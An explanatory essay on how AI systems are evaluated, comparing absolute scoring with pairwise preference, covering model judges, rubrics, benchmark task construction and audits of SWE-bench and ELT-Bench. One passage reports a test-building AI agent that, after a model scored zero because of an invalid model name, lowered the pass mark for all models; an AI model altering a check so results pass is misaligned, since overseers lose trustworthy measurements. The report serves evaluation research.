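# Where the work lies in absolute and comparative evaluation of AI systems

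## Absolute scoring, comparative evaluation and the claim about their work

There are two basic ways to evaluate an AI system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. In absolute scoring, also called pointwise evaluation, a judge marks each answer on its own. The percentage of exam questions answered correctly is an absolute score. In comparative evaluation, a judge decides which of two or more answers to the same request is best. A comparison of two answers is called pairwise. The best-known comparative result is the ranking on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers. Chip Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (2025) dates the first use of comparative evaluation to rank AI models to 2021, at the AI company Anthropic.

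Absolute scoring and comparative evaluation appear to demand different kinds of work. In *AI Engineering*, a 2025 handbook for people who build applications on AI models, Huyen claims that most of the effort in absolute scoring goes into designing the test, and that ranking the systems afterward is easy. In comparative evaluation, she claims, both collecting the judgments and turning them into a ranking are hard.

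### Two models, five requests

In an invented example, two models, A and B, answer the same five requests. A judge first scores each of the ten answers out of 10, without seeing the other model's answer. The judge then compares the two answers to each request and picks the better one or declares a tie.

| Request | Mark for A | Mark for B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | 10 | 10 | Tie |
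| Summarise a two-page lease | 8 | 7 | A |
| Draft a condolence note to a colleague | 7 | 6 | A |
| Explain to a child why the sky is blue | 8 | 7 | A |
| Plan three days in Lisbon on a fixed budget | 4 | 9 | B |

Model B ranks first by average mark, 7.8 to 7.4, but model A ranks first by preference, with three wins to one. Both rankings follow correctly from the same ten answers. They differ because a preference records which answer was better but not by how much. A was slightly better three times, and B was much better once, when A's travel plan exceeded the budget.

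Scores record how much better one response is than another, but only if the judge uses the scale consistently, so that an 8 for a lease summary means the same as an 8 for an explanation to a child. Stanford University's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on preference data, describes the same tradeoff, in which ratings give more information than an ordering but introduce calibration problems.

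When forced to choose, real judges can also pick a winner between answers they score almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged paired answers. When they scored the answers separately on a 10-point scale, the average gap was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge's scores differed significantly between the two sets of answers. When asked to compare the answers, both judges still picked winners, but on many questions where the scores were nearly equal, the winner changed between repetitions.

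### The steps both styles share

Both kinds of evaluation have four steps. Someone chooses the tasks, each of which is one request with any files, environment and instructions it needs. Someone then obtains answers from each system, a judge assesses them, and a calculation combines the judgments into a score or a ranking. In the example, the two styles differed only from the third step on.

*AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), describes the product of any AI evaluation as a table with a row for each system, a column for each task, and the result in each cell. A cell may hold a pass or a fail, a fraction for partial credit, or nothing if the system never attempted the task. In its account, the table for SWE-bench, a test in which systems repair real software, has 134 rows and 500 columns. Each row is a model plus a scaffold, the surrounding software that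 lets the model search, use tools and recover from errors. A good scaffold can raise the result, so the second step, collecting the results, already affects what the final number measures.

A mark fills one cell of such a table, while a preference compares two cells in the same column. Marks can always yield preferences (an 8 beats a 7), but preferences cannot yield marks, which is why the last step differs so much between the two styles. Marks can be averaged directly, whereas preferences among many systems need a rule to convert wins and losses into an order. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each system one score and derives each pair's odds of winning from the difference between their scores.

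### Choices that often travel together

An evaluator of AI systems can decide separately whether the judge returns a mark or a preference, whether the tasks come from a fixed set or from users, and whether a program, a person or a language model does the judging. Discussions of AI evaluation tend to combine these decisions by contrasting "benchmarks", which have fixed questions and automatic marking, with "arenas", where members of the public ask what they like and vote.

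| Evaluation | What the judge returns | Where the tasks come from | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | Mark | Fixed set | Program |
| MT-Bench (open-ended requests), in its 1–10 form | Mark | Fixed set | Language model |
| Arena-Hard | Preference | Fixed set | Language model |
| Arena | Preference | Users | The users themselves |
| Screening of answers in a live product | Mark | Users | Language model |

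Arena-Hard is the clearest example of comparative judgment separated from Arena's other features. Its requests are fixed in advance, and a language model picks the better answer. It compares each system's answer with that of a single reference system, which *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) calls the "anchor". The same requests can also be used for absolute scoring. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had a panel of nine model judges score 42 systems from 0 to 5 on requests from Arena-Hard and two other fixed sets, and in a further experiment had judges state preferences instead.

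Programs rarely do comparative evaluation, because a program that can identify the better of two answers has usually already scored each one.

A/B testing resembles comparative evaluation but is a different method. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to system A or system B and compares what the two groups do, for instance how much they buy. Huyen points out that each user sees one system at a time, whereas in comparative evaluation the judge sees the competing answers together. The company infers which system is better from the difference between the two groups' averages, without asking users to compare answers.

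### Language models as judges

For some tasks, a program can check a model's output. If a model writes a function for the greatest common divisor, a test can run it on 15 and 20 and check that the result is 5. No such test exists for a condolence note. People can judge one, but that takes time and money, and evaluators increasingly use language models instead, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge.

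The judge model receives written instructions along with the material. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes instructions for both styles. For absolute scoring, the judge must consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, then give a whole number from 0 to 100 without explanation. For comparison, it must choose the better of two responses and may declare a tie only when they are "truly indistinguishable". Evaluators can also provide a good reference answer, a few examples judged beforehand, or a rubric (a written list of criteria), which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists as common forms of help.

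Speed and price explain much of the appeal of model judges. Huyen's *predictive human preference* (2024) estimated that 10,000 comparisons by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would cost $200 to $500. In a 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues that Huyen cites, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85 percent of the time on MT-Bench, while the humans agreed with one another 81 percent of the time. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reports that model judges can approach human-level agreement on open-ended text, but that their recurring faults include sensitivity to the wording of instructions and bias toward long answers and their own answers.

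Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, is the fault people most often associate with comparison, but absolute scoring has a version of it too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that model judges marking by rubric tend to prefer score options at particular positions in the rubric, so reordering the options can change the mark.

Scores can also change because someone has changed the judge. Huyen gives the example of an application whose coherence score rises from 90 to 92 percent in a month. The application may have improved, or a colleague may have fixed a typo in the judge's instructions and made it more lenient. Scores for criteria with the same name may not be comparable either. When Huyen wrote, three open-source tools offered a criterion called faithfulness, but one scored it from 1 to 5, another gave 0 or 1, and the third answered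 yes or no, each under different instructions.

### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, reliability is how far a measurement would stay the same if someone repeated it with other tasks, other judges or another run. Validity is how far the evidence supports the way people interpret and use a result. Stanford University's *Reliability*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. A thermometer whose readings change at random cannot be usefully accurate either.

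An AI evaluation can be consistently wrong in the same way. Suppose a model judge favours whichever answer it reads first, and the evaluator always puts model A's answer first. A wins most of the comparisons, and wins again when the evaluator repeats the run the next day or uses a hundred new requests. The result is reliable, but it isn't valid evidence that A writes better answers, because the order of display produced it. More data of the same kind would only make the evaluator more confident. Truong and Koyejo cite position bias as an error that an analysis of reliability can miss, because the error itself can be reliable. The evaluator could detect it by showing the judge every pair in both orders.

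### Huyen's four premises and her case for comparing

Huyen makes her claim in Chapter 3 of *AI Engineering*, under the heading "Challenges of Comparative Evaluation". The claim has four premises, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. The first uses the word "metric" to mean the rule that turns an answer into a number.

1. In absolute scoring, the hard part is designing the tasks and the metrics.
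2. Computing a ranking from the resulting scores is easy.
3. In comparative evaluation, gathering the signal, that is, the judges' preferences, is hard.
4. Computing a ranking from those preferences is hard as well.

Other writers have independently reached parts of this conclusion. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide to building benchmarks, calls turning a vague idea into a metric the most difficult part of the design, which is close to the first premise. *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced Arena, names as its main challenges collecting fresh and varied questions from users, ensuring the quality of noisy human votes, and finding a ranking method that copes with a large number of models, which correspond to the third and fourth premises. Large numbers of models are difficult partly because 20 models make 190 different pairs, and each new model has to be compared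 with some of the others. *Notes on ‘AI Engineering’ (Chip Huyen) chapter 3* (2025), one reader's summary, also lists a lack of standardisation and the difficulty of converting comparative results into absolute ones among the challenges Huyen describes.

In these premises, "hard" can mean that a step takes a lot of labour or money, or that it is easy to get wrong. Averaging the five marks in the example takes a few seconds, so the second premise looks obvious in the first sense. But 7.8 against 7.4 may not be enough to put B above A, so the premise needs evidence if "hard" means easy to get wrong.

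Huyen recommends comparative evaluation as an addition to fixed tests and A/B testing, though she sees much difficulty in it. She would not have users settle questions of fact, such as whether mobile phone radiation is linked to brain tumours, by picking the answer they like.

Her first reason for comparing is that it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to say how good either one is. Most people can tell which of two songs they prefer but would struggle to give either a mark. She expects this to matter more as models improve. She cites the developers of Llama 2, a Meta language model, who reported that people could still give useful feedback by comparing two pieces of writing when the writing was beyond what the best of them could produce.

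She also thinks that comparison does not saturate. A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, lasted only about a year before its makers had to release a harder successor, SuperGLUE. A comparison has no top score, so it can keep separating systems as long as developers release stronger ones.

Her remaining reason is that comparison is relatively hard to game. A developer can raise a model's score on a fixed test by training it on the reference answers, but she sees no equally easy way to cheat when a judge chooses between two answers. She writes that this is why many people trust public comparative leaderboards more than any other public ranking.

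## Writing tasks for an absolute test

A mark is of little use unless the task is sound. For example, a task might ask a system to plan three days in Lisbon on a fixed budget. If the task doesn't state the budget, a judge who deducts marks for overspending penalises the system for exceeding a limit it was never given. If the budget is 50 euros, every system may fail because no plan can meet it. If the system has to look up hotel prices and the lookup tool is down, it loses marks for the tool's failure. And if every system plans the trip perfectly, the evaluator still can't tell which is best.

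A task therefore needs a complete specification, a solution known to exist, a working environment, and a difficulty at which systems get different results. Writing the request is quick. Tasks often don't meet these conditions, and most of the work is checking whether they do.

### How experts build a task

*SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026) describes this work in unusual detail. The test measures how well AI agents, which use tools to carry out a job over many steps, handle business spreadsheets. A typical task requires changes to almost 600 cells.

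To write the test's tasks, finance professionals first built complete, correct spreadsheets from company filings and financial reports. They then turned each spreadsheet into a task by deleting a section for the system to fill in, planting errors for it to find, or specifying a chart for it to draw. Because the author starts with the answer, every task is guaranteed to have a solution.

Someone other than the task's author might not be able to reach the same solution, so two professionals who had no part in writing the task tried to solve it using only the instruction and the unfinished spreadsheet. If their solutions differed from the original, the instruction might have left something out. These reviewers also checked both files for unintended errors. Tasks that failed went back to their authors for repair and were then reviewed again. A senior expert settled disagreements.

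The team reviewed about 400 candidate tasks this way and released 321. Of these, 225 passed in the first round, 80 in the second and 16 in the third, so 96 needed repair. Experienced professionals who knew that colleagues would check their work thus produced a usable task on the first attempt only a little more than half the time.

FrontierCode, a programming test from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, adds further checks. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that maintainers of well-known open-source projects write the tasks. The test is meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept the system's code into the project, which is a higher standard than whether the code works. After writing a task, the maintainer tries to pass it with deliberately incomplete work. The maintainer also writes a valid solution that differs from the official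 one, to see whether the marking would wrongly fail it, and then four solutions of varying quality that should receive different scores. An experienced lead reviews the result, followed by a Cognition researcher, and most tasks go back for revision more than once.

Sometimes even the raw material is hard to find, as with financial audits, which rely on confidential records. For *FINANCIALAUDITBENCH* (2026), Huang, Babu and colleagues invented six companies with an average of 179 files each, whose amounts and dates had to agree. They generated the files from a model of about 250 linked variables, based partly on privacy-protected statistics from real audits. Auditors read the files and pointed out anything implausible or missing, and the team corrected the model and regenerated the files.

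### Hours per task

Dividing the experts' hours by the number of released tasks gives a rough price for each one.

| Test | Released tasks | Expert hours | Hours per released task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | 321 | Over 1,500 | About 4.7 |
| FinancialAuditBench | 90 | A little over 1,100 | About 12 |
| FrontierCode | 150 | Over 6,000 | Over 40 |

FrontierCode reports the amount of work per task, which implies a total of about three years of full-time work for one person.

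The averages hide large differences between types of task. In SpreadsheetBench 2, it took about 2 hours to write a task that involved filling in a simple template, 4 for a financial model, 5 for finding errors, and almost 16 for a chart. Charts probably took so long because a program can compare cells with a reference spreadsheet but can't easily compare charts, so experts had to write a separate list of criteria for each one (24 items in one case).

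FinancialAuditBench's 12 hours per task could also be counted as 24 hours per document, because its 90 tasks use 45 audit documents. A system has to complete each document in one task and review it in another. But the team spent some of those hours on the model that generates the companies, and it can reuse that model.

The figure for SpreadsheetBench 2 excludes extra quality checks by the team and its data suppliers, and FrontierCode's figure includes the maintainers' hours but not those of the Cognition researchers who reviewed every task. The builders of each test reported their own hours, and Cognition advertises its figure as a sign of quality. Still, tests of professional work normally seem to take hours of skilled work per task.

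### SWE-bench: borrowed tasks and their flaws

It takes less effort to collect tasks from work that people have already done. SWE-bench, a software-repair test from 2023, uses problems that users or developers reported in 12 open-source projects and that programmers later fixed. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to write the tasks, solutions or tests. The system receives the report and the code from before the repair. A program then runs the tests that came with the real repair, along with older tests that check that nothing else has broken. The system passes if its version of the code passes them all.

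But they weren't made for evaluation. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers looking at each. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the developers flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1 percent for tests that might fail a valid solution. One task required the system's code to issue a warning in the exact words that programmers had agreed on in a discussion the system couldn't see.

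OpenAI removed 68.3 percent of the tasks. It removed a task if any one of the three developers raised a serious objection, so the true share of unusable tasks was probably lower. It assembled SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, from the rest. The best result for GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, rose from 16 percent on the original test to 33.2 percent on the new one. Success rates also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the improvement didn't come only from picking easier tasks, and much of the model's apparent weakness was due to flaws in the original test.

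SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of AI progress in programming. But by early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI examined why models still failed the remaining tasks. Its engineers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had serious flaws, even though three developers had approved each one in 2024.

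In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of solving the problem. For one task, the solution had to include a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the task description. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered behaviour that the description didn't specify. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three faults.

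The audit covered tasks that a strong model often failed, so its rate can't be applied to the other 362. But 59.4 percent of 138 is 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the whole test. A system that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84 percent, only three points above the best result at the time. That left little room to measure real improvement. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the answers. It stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks, instead. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety announced that it was also moving its public dashboard to the new test.

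The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, soon failed too. Its best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI audited it as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the test's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any flaws in the other 445.

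The best score, 80.3 percent, means about 587 passes, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound. At least 56 of the passes must therefore have come from broken tasks. Such tasks can raise a score as well as lower it. Some had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass, and a model may guess or remember a detail that an overly strict test requires.

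OpenAI traces the flaws to the source of the tasks. Programmers write problem reports for colleagues, who can ask questions, and they write tests to check one particular repair. OpenAI advises having experienced developers write new tasks specifically for evaluation. FrontierCode uses this method, which is expensive.

### Can AI do the work?

If AI models could build sound tasks, most of this work would disappear. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes close to full automation. Its software turns public logs of programmers' conversations with coding agents into CropChat, a set of 242 programming tasks.

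Language models do almost everything in this process. They sort the logs into episodes with one goal each, rebuild the software environment, and write a task description and the tests. The checks resemble those in SpreadsheetBench 2. A separate model tries to solve the task from the description alone, and if the test results conflict with a review of its solution, another model revises the tests. The tests must also reject versions of the real solution that were deliberately damaged to break one requirement each.

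Of 338 suitable episodes, 242 (71.6 percent) became tasks. The software rejected 34 because the programmer's own code fell below its quality standard and 27 because it couldn't produce an acceptable description. Another 33 failed in testing, often because the real solution contradicted the description. Two more lacked a working environment or complete records.

Each finished task used an average of 18.2 million input tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from repeated readings of stored text, and 1.77 "active worker hours". The workers are programs that ran in parallel and did 428 hours of work in 44 hours of elapsed time, so the 1.77 hours can't be compared with the 4.7 hours of expert time behind a SpreadsheetBench 2 task. People contributed the original conversations and code, which they had produced for other reasons.

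Automation changes who checks the tasks, but they still need checking. Checks and the revisions they caused took up 69 percent of the tokens in CropChat's records. The checks also missed some problems. In a sample of 54 tasks, the descriptions fully covered only 75 to 78 percent of the programmers' requirements, although Lu, Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to strict marking and to requests unrelated to changing code. For 30 tasks whose tests the software had revised, the final tests still rejected 34 percent of one model's correct solutions and 49 percent of another's, with a third model judging correctness.

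Human reviewers gave a better verdict on CropEnterprise, a sister set that the same software built from a company's private records. Four engineers who had written the original code reviewed 28 of its tasks. They accepted every description they got to and called 85 percent of those an exact match for the work. This is good evidence that the software recovers what the programmers were doing, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are complete, because people who already know the solution can easily overlook missing details that a stranger would need.

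*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that builds programming tests from changes Meta's engineers made to the company's code. The system under test receives the title and summary of a change and has to write the code, and a language model compares the result with what the engineer wrote. Engineering experts reviewed a random sample of 30 tasks, one expert per task, and found missing details. They rated 15 tasks good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor.

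The experts also checked 58 of the marks and found 5 wrong. In all five, the marking model had failed a system for not supplying details of the engineer's code that the task description omitted, such as the priority order of some items. The sample is small, but OpenAI's developers found the same fault in SWE-bench. Engineers write summaries of their changes for colleagues, and neither an AI agent nor a program can recover requirements that the summaries leave out.

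The agent also mistook a fault in the environment for a weak model. While it was building the first of Meta's tests, one model scored 0 percent because of an invalid model name, and the agent responded by lowering the pass mark for all models. The team later withdrew its approval of the resulting test. People reviewed every test before accepting it and intervened in the construction of three of the five.

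For now, AI may be more useful for checking tasks than for writing them. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, agents found 200 broken tasks and engineers found 249. If the engineers' count includes all 200, the agents caught about 80% of the broken tasks. OpenAI says that such flaws used to be too expensive to look for at scale. Agents make a large audit cheaper, but this one still needed five engineers for each suspicious task to show how much the agents had undercounted.

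### Choosing tasks that separate systems

A sound task is useless for ranking two systems if both solve it or both fail it. Suppose systems A and B attempt 100 tasks. Both solve 60, neither solves 25, only A solves 10, and only B solves 5. A's five-point lead comes entirely from the 15 tasks on which they differ, though each of the other 85 took just as much work to write.

A test can fail to separate models because its tasks are too easy. As an experiment, Shahidi and colleagues built a test from 57 trivial changes of no more than five lines each. Four models of different strength scored between 91 and 95 percent, a difference of at most three tasks.

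Very hard tasks have the same defect. In *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2*, eight models scored between 7 and 53 percent on filling in templates, but only between 3 and 12 percent on finding and repairing errors. The error-repair tasks had taken more than twice as long to build, yet they distinguished much less between the models. They may become more useful when stronger models start to solve them.

Test makers can therefore screen tasks by trying them on systems whose relative strength they think they know. The agent at Meta ran four models on each draft test. It accepted a draft only if every model passed between 10 and 85 percent of the tasks and each clearly stronger model beat each weaker one by at least five points. One draft failed because Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70 percent and the supposedly weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 68 percent. The agent then replaced 81 of the 96 tasks with ones involving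 larger code changes, and the scores moved to 67 and 59 percent.

Test makers who keep changing the tasks until the expected winner wins risk circular reasoning, because the test may only confirm their expectations. Sonnet 4.6 might be as good as Opus 4.7 at small changes, in which case dropping those tasks hides one of its strengths. Shahidi and colleagues tried to limit this risk by changing the general rule for choosing tasks and forbidding the agent to delete individual tasks because the wrong model had solved them. They then ran the finished tests on models they had not used in the screening. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 65.8 percent of the tasks and its predecessor GPT-5.4 passed 60.5 percent, which is the expected order.

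That result makes it unlikely that the tests merely reflect quirks of the Claude models used to build them. It can't show that the small changes should have been removed. This kind of screening also doesn't detect vague tasks, because a missing detail can lower every model's score by the same amount without changing how the models rank.

### Replacing a test

Tasks of the right difficulty become too easy as AI systems improve. FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) announced its successor less than five months later. On average, the new reference solutions change 67 percent more files and 89 percent more lines of code than those in version 1.1, a revision of the first test.

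A test can lose much of its power to separate the leading systems long before any of them comes close to full marks. On the old version, six leading models scored between 47.0 and 54.6 percent, and no system scored higher. On version 2.0 the same six range from 23.9 to 45.5 percent, so the gap between best and worst has nearly tripled.

The ranking also changed. A model called SWE-2 came third of the six on version 1.1 and last on version 2.0. The new version covers more kinds of work and sets stricter standards, so it measures something slightly different, and scores on the two versions aren't interchangeable. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page in the research organisation Epoch AI's collection of test results, therefore lists them separately. Each time a version is replaced, the evaluator has to write a new set of tasks, and the record of progress is interrupted.

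### How far the first premise holds

Huyen's first premise is that designing the tasks and the metrics is the hard part of absolute scoring. This evidence fits the part about tasks well. Writing a task takes from several hours to more than 40 hours of expert time and is easy to get wrong. SWE-bench Verified still contained at least 82 seriously flawed tasks after 93 developers had screened it, and its recommended successor turned out to be worse.

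The most common flaw found in these audits also explains why the premise mentions tasks and metrics together. On their own, the description of the pylint task that needed `get_annotation` is a reasonable request and its tests are reasonable checks on the original repair, but the tests require something that isn't in the description. Comparative evaluation avoids some of this trouble. Judges can compare two travel plans for Lisbon even if the request omitted the budget and nobody has worked out an ideal plan, although they may then disagree about how much to spend.

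Much of the work here was checking, repairing and replacing tasks, some of it years after the test was released, so "designing" is too narrow a word for it. The difficulty also depends on what the test is for. A task that asks for a function to find the greatest common divisor takes minutes to write and check, but all current systems solve it. The tasks that take a lot of work are those hard enough to separate the best systems, and they have to become harder as the systems improve.

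## Turning an answer into a score

Huyen's first premise is that the metric, like the task, is one of the hard parts of absolute scoring. A metric's score stands for a quality the evaluator cares about, such as whether a patient could safely follow some medical advice, but it does not always reflect that quality. For example, a metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary can give a high score to a summary that leaves out the word "not".

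One task in ELT-Bench, a test of data engineering, was to give each country's growth rate in gross national product (GNP), the total income of its residents. An AI agent gave Aruba's rate as a fraction, 0.0441, while the reference answer gave the same rate as a percentage, 4.41. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) report in *ELT-Bench-Verified* that all 178 of the agent's values differed from the reference only in this way, and that the checking program marked every one wrong.

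### Four metrics for one answer

Suppose a system has to calculate Aruba's growth rate from a table and explain it to a reader who knows no economics. It answers that the rate is 0.0441 and that the island's total income grew by about 4.4 percent. It attributes this growth mainly to an increase in tourists, although the table contains nothing about tourists.

| Metric | Result for this answer | Score |
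|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.0441 differs from the reference, 4.41 | 0% |
| Program test | The program accepts a fraction or a percentage and ignores the explanation | 100% |
| Rubric | 5 points for the rate, 3 for plain language, 0 of 2 for naming the years, minus 4 for an unsupported cause | 40% |
| Overall mark | A judge finds the answer clear and gives it 8 out of 10 | 80% |

The metrics further down the table need more judgment. Exact match needs none once someone has written the reference answer, so it suits multiple-choice questions. A program test can accept many different correct answers, because it checks what an answer does. In one HumanEval problem, the model must write a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given limit, and a program runs the function on seven lists. Huyen advises using such tests wherever a task allows them.

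Even when tests determine whether a program works, the evaluator still has choices to make, such as how many attempts to allow. HumanEval's score, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests. A model that solves five of ten problems within three attempts has a pass@3 of 50 percent. The same model would normally have a lower pass@1 and a higher pass@10.

With a rubric, a judge can assess things a program can't check, one at a time. A judge who gives an overall mark has to decide what matters and how much, and a reader can't tell from the 8 out of 10 whether the judge noticed the tourists.

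Judges disagree more when they have more freedom in how they score an answer. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built on unsolved biomedical research questions, first had model judges score answers on a few broad qualities. The correlation between different judges' scores was only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It rose to 0.82 when the judges used a fixed checklist of five to eight criteria for each question. The experiment compared the model judges only with each other, so they may have agreed while applying a poor checklist.

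### Building and checking a rubric

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics on a large scale. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese test, gives HealthBench's median as 11 criteria per conversation.

Each criterion is a statement that the judge marks as met or not met, and is worth between −10 and 10 points. One criterion adds 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the most points an answer could earn.

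Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used these rubrics to mark the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The overviews earned 38.2 percent of the available points. They earned 54.2 percent for accuracy but only 21.6 percent for completeness, so much of the loss came from omissions. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2 percent of the overviews made it. A single total does not distinguish omissions from errors. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a method that records merits and errors separately. Under that method, the answer about Aruba would show 8 points earned and 4 lost.

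OpenAI used its GPT-4.1 model to apply the criteria and compared its verdicts with those of physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the 60,896 physician verdicts used in this comparison. The verdicts cover 29,511 pairs of one answer and one criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of these pairs. GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians was 0.709 on macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On a sample of 3,000, Agnoli and colleagues got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for the physicians' agreement with one another.

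GPT-4.1 therefore matches a typical physician about as well as another physician would. That is a modest standard, since physicians disagree on more than a fifth of the cases. The check also covers only the 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, not the thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would do little to make marking more consistent. Differences in overall strictness explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, while 81.8 percent came from the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer tasks would therefore help somewhat, although these problems explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

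A language model can also write the first draft of a rubric. Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *OfficeTown* for a test of office work set in simulated organisations. One model drafted criteria for each task, and a separate model review checked them for errors, gaps, overlaps and unjustified restrictions. Then 71 experts assessed the tasks and criteria. The records of this stage cover 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 criteria, and the experts recommended 3,842 edits, removals, mergers and splits. The finished test has 406 tasks and 4,836 criteria. The team continued to adapt and select criteria after the expert review without another human review, so the experts didn't approve every final wording.

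### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

The OfficeTown experts also rated each criterion's importance. A critical criterion has a base weight of 25, a major one 13, a minor one 7 and an optional one 3. Criteria in the same group share their weight. Wei and colleagues calculate two results from the same verdicts. The weighted score is the average share of the weight that a system's answers earn. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the answer meets every required criterion.

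The two results can rank systems differently. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 50.7 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 39.4 percent, but Terra had the higher weighted score, 76.1 to 67.5. Fourteen of Claude's tasks scored zero because the evaluation failed, but leaving them out would raise its weighted score only to about 70, so they don't explain Terra's lead. Claude more often delivered complete work, while Terra's answers met more of the requirements on average.

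*AI Evals*, a practical guide based on courses for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends the all-or-nothing calculation because a team can't tell what has improved for users when a weighted score rises from 3.2 to 3.7. But the better choice depends on how people will use the work. A client can't use a finished audit if one critical figure is wrong, but a mostly correct draft still helps an accountant who plans to revise it.

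### Good work rejected, bad work accepted

A grader can wrongly lower a system's score by rejecting good work, as the program that failed 0.0441 did, or wrongly raise it by accepting bad work, as a judge does when giving full marks to the invented tourists.

Zanoli and colleagues searched all of ELT-Bench for correct answers that had been marked wrong. Its 100 tasks require agents to collect data from several sources, load it into a data warehouse and turn it into a total of 203 tables. A table passes only if its columns match the reference. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 loaded the data successfully in 96 tasks, but only 46 of the 203 tables passed, or 22.66 percent. This seemed low because AI systems did much better on related database work.

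The audit covered all 660 mismatched columns from the 81 tasks in which the agent's tables failed the column check. For each column, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a database query that would reproduce the reference values exactly. It found one for 630 columns and used these queries to work out why the agent's results differed. A data engineer read every report and assigned a cause. Three other people classified a sample of 50 columns, and their agreement on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault was 94.7 percent.

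Faults in the benchmark caused 218 of the mismatches, or 33.0 percent. In 156 columns, the checking program had rejected an answer equivalent to the reference. Another 32 had ambiguous descriptions, and 30 had reference values that no reasonable query could produce. One of those 30 was supposed to flag posts by the "most influential user". The reference flagged users with a reputation of exactly 995, although others had more than 87,000.

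At least one such fault appeared in 82.7 percent of the 81 failed tasks, but most of these tasks also contained mistakes by the agent. Only 14.8 percent of the 81 had benchmark faults alone.

Zanoli and colleagues corrected the checking program and deleted the 30 columns with unusable reference values. They didn't replace those values, because three engineers who wrote their own queries for the columns agreed with one another only 57.8 percent of the time on average. They kept the ambiguous descriptions because they thought agents should be able to handle unclear requests. The agent's score rose from 22.66 to 32.51 percent, or from 46 tables to 66. A second agent's score rose from 41 tables to 66, so the first agent no longer had a lead.

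The audit examined only columns that had failed, so it could find good work that the program had rejected but not bad work that the program had accepted. Its corrections could therefore only raise scores.

### What it costs to test a grader

Measuring both errors requires some work known to be good and some known to be bad. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, built such a collection to test models that judge computer use. Annotators wrote pairs of nearly identical instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Each recording is good work for its own instruction and bad work for the other. In one mismatched case, the instruction is to draw a logo with a triangle, but the 115-step recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it as requested.

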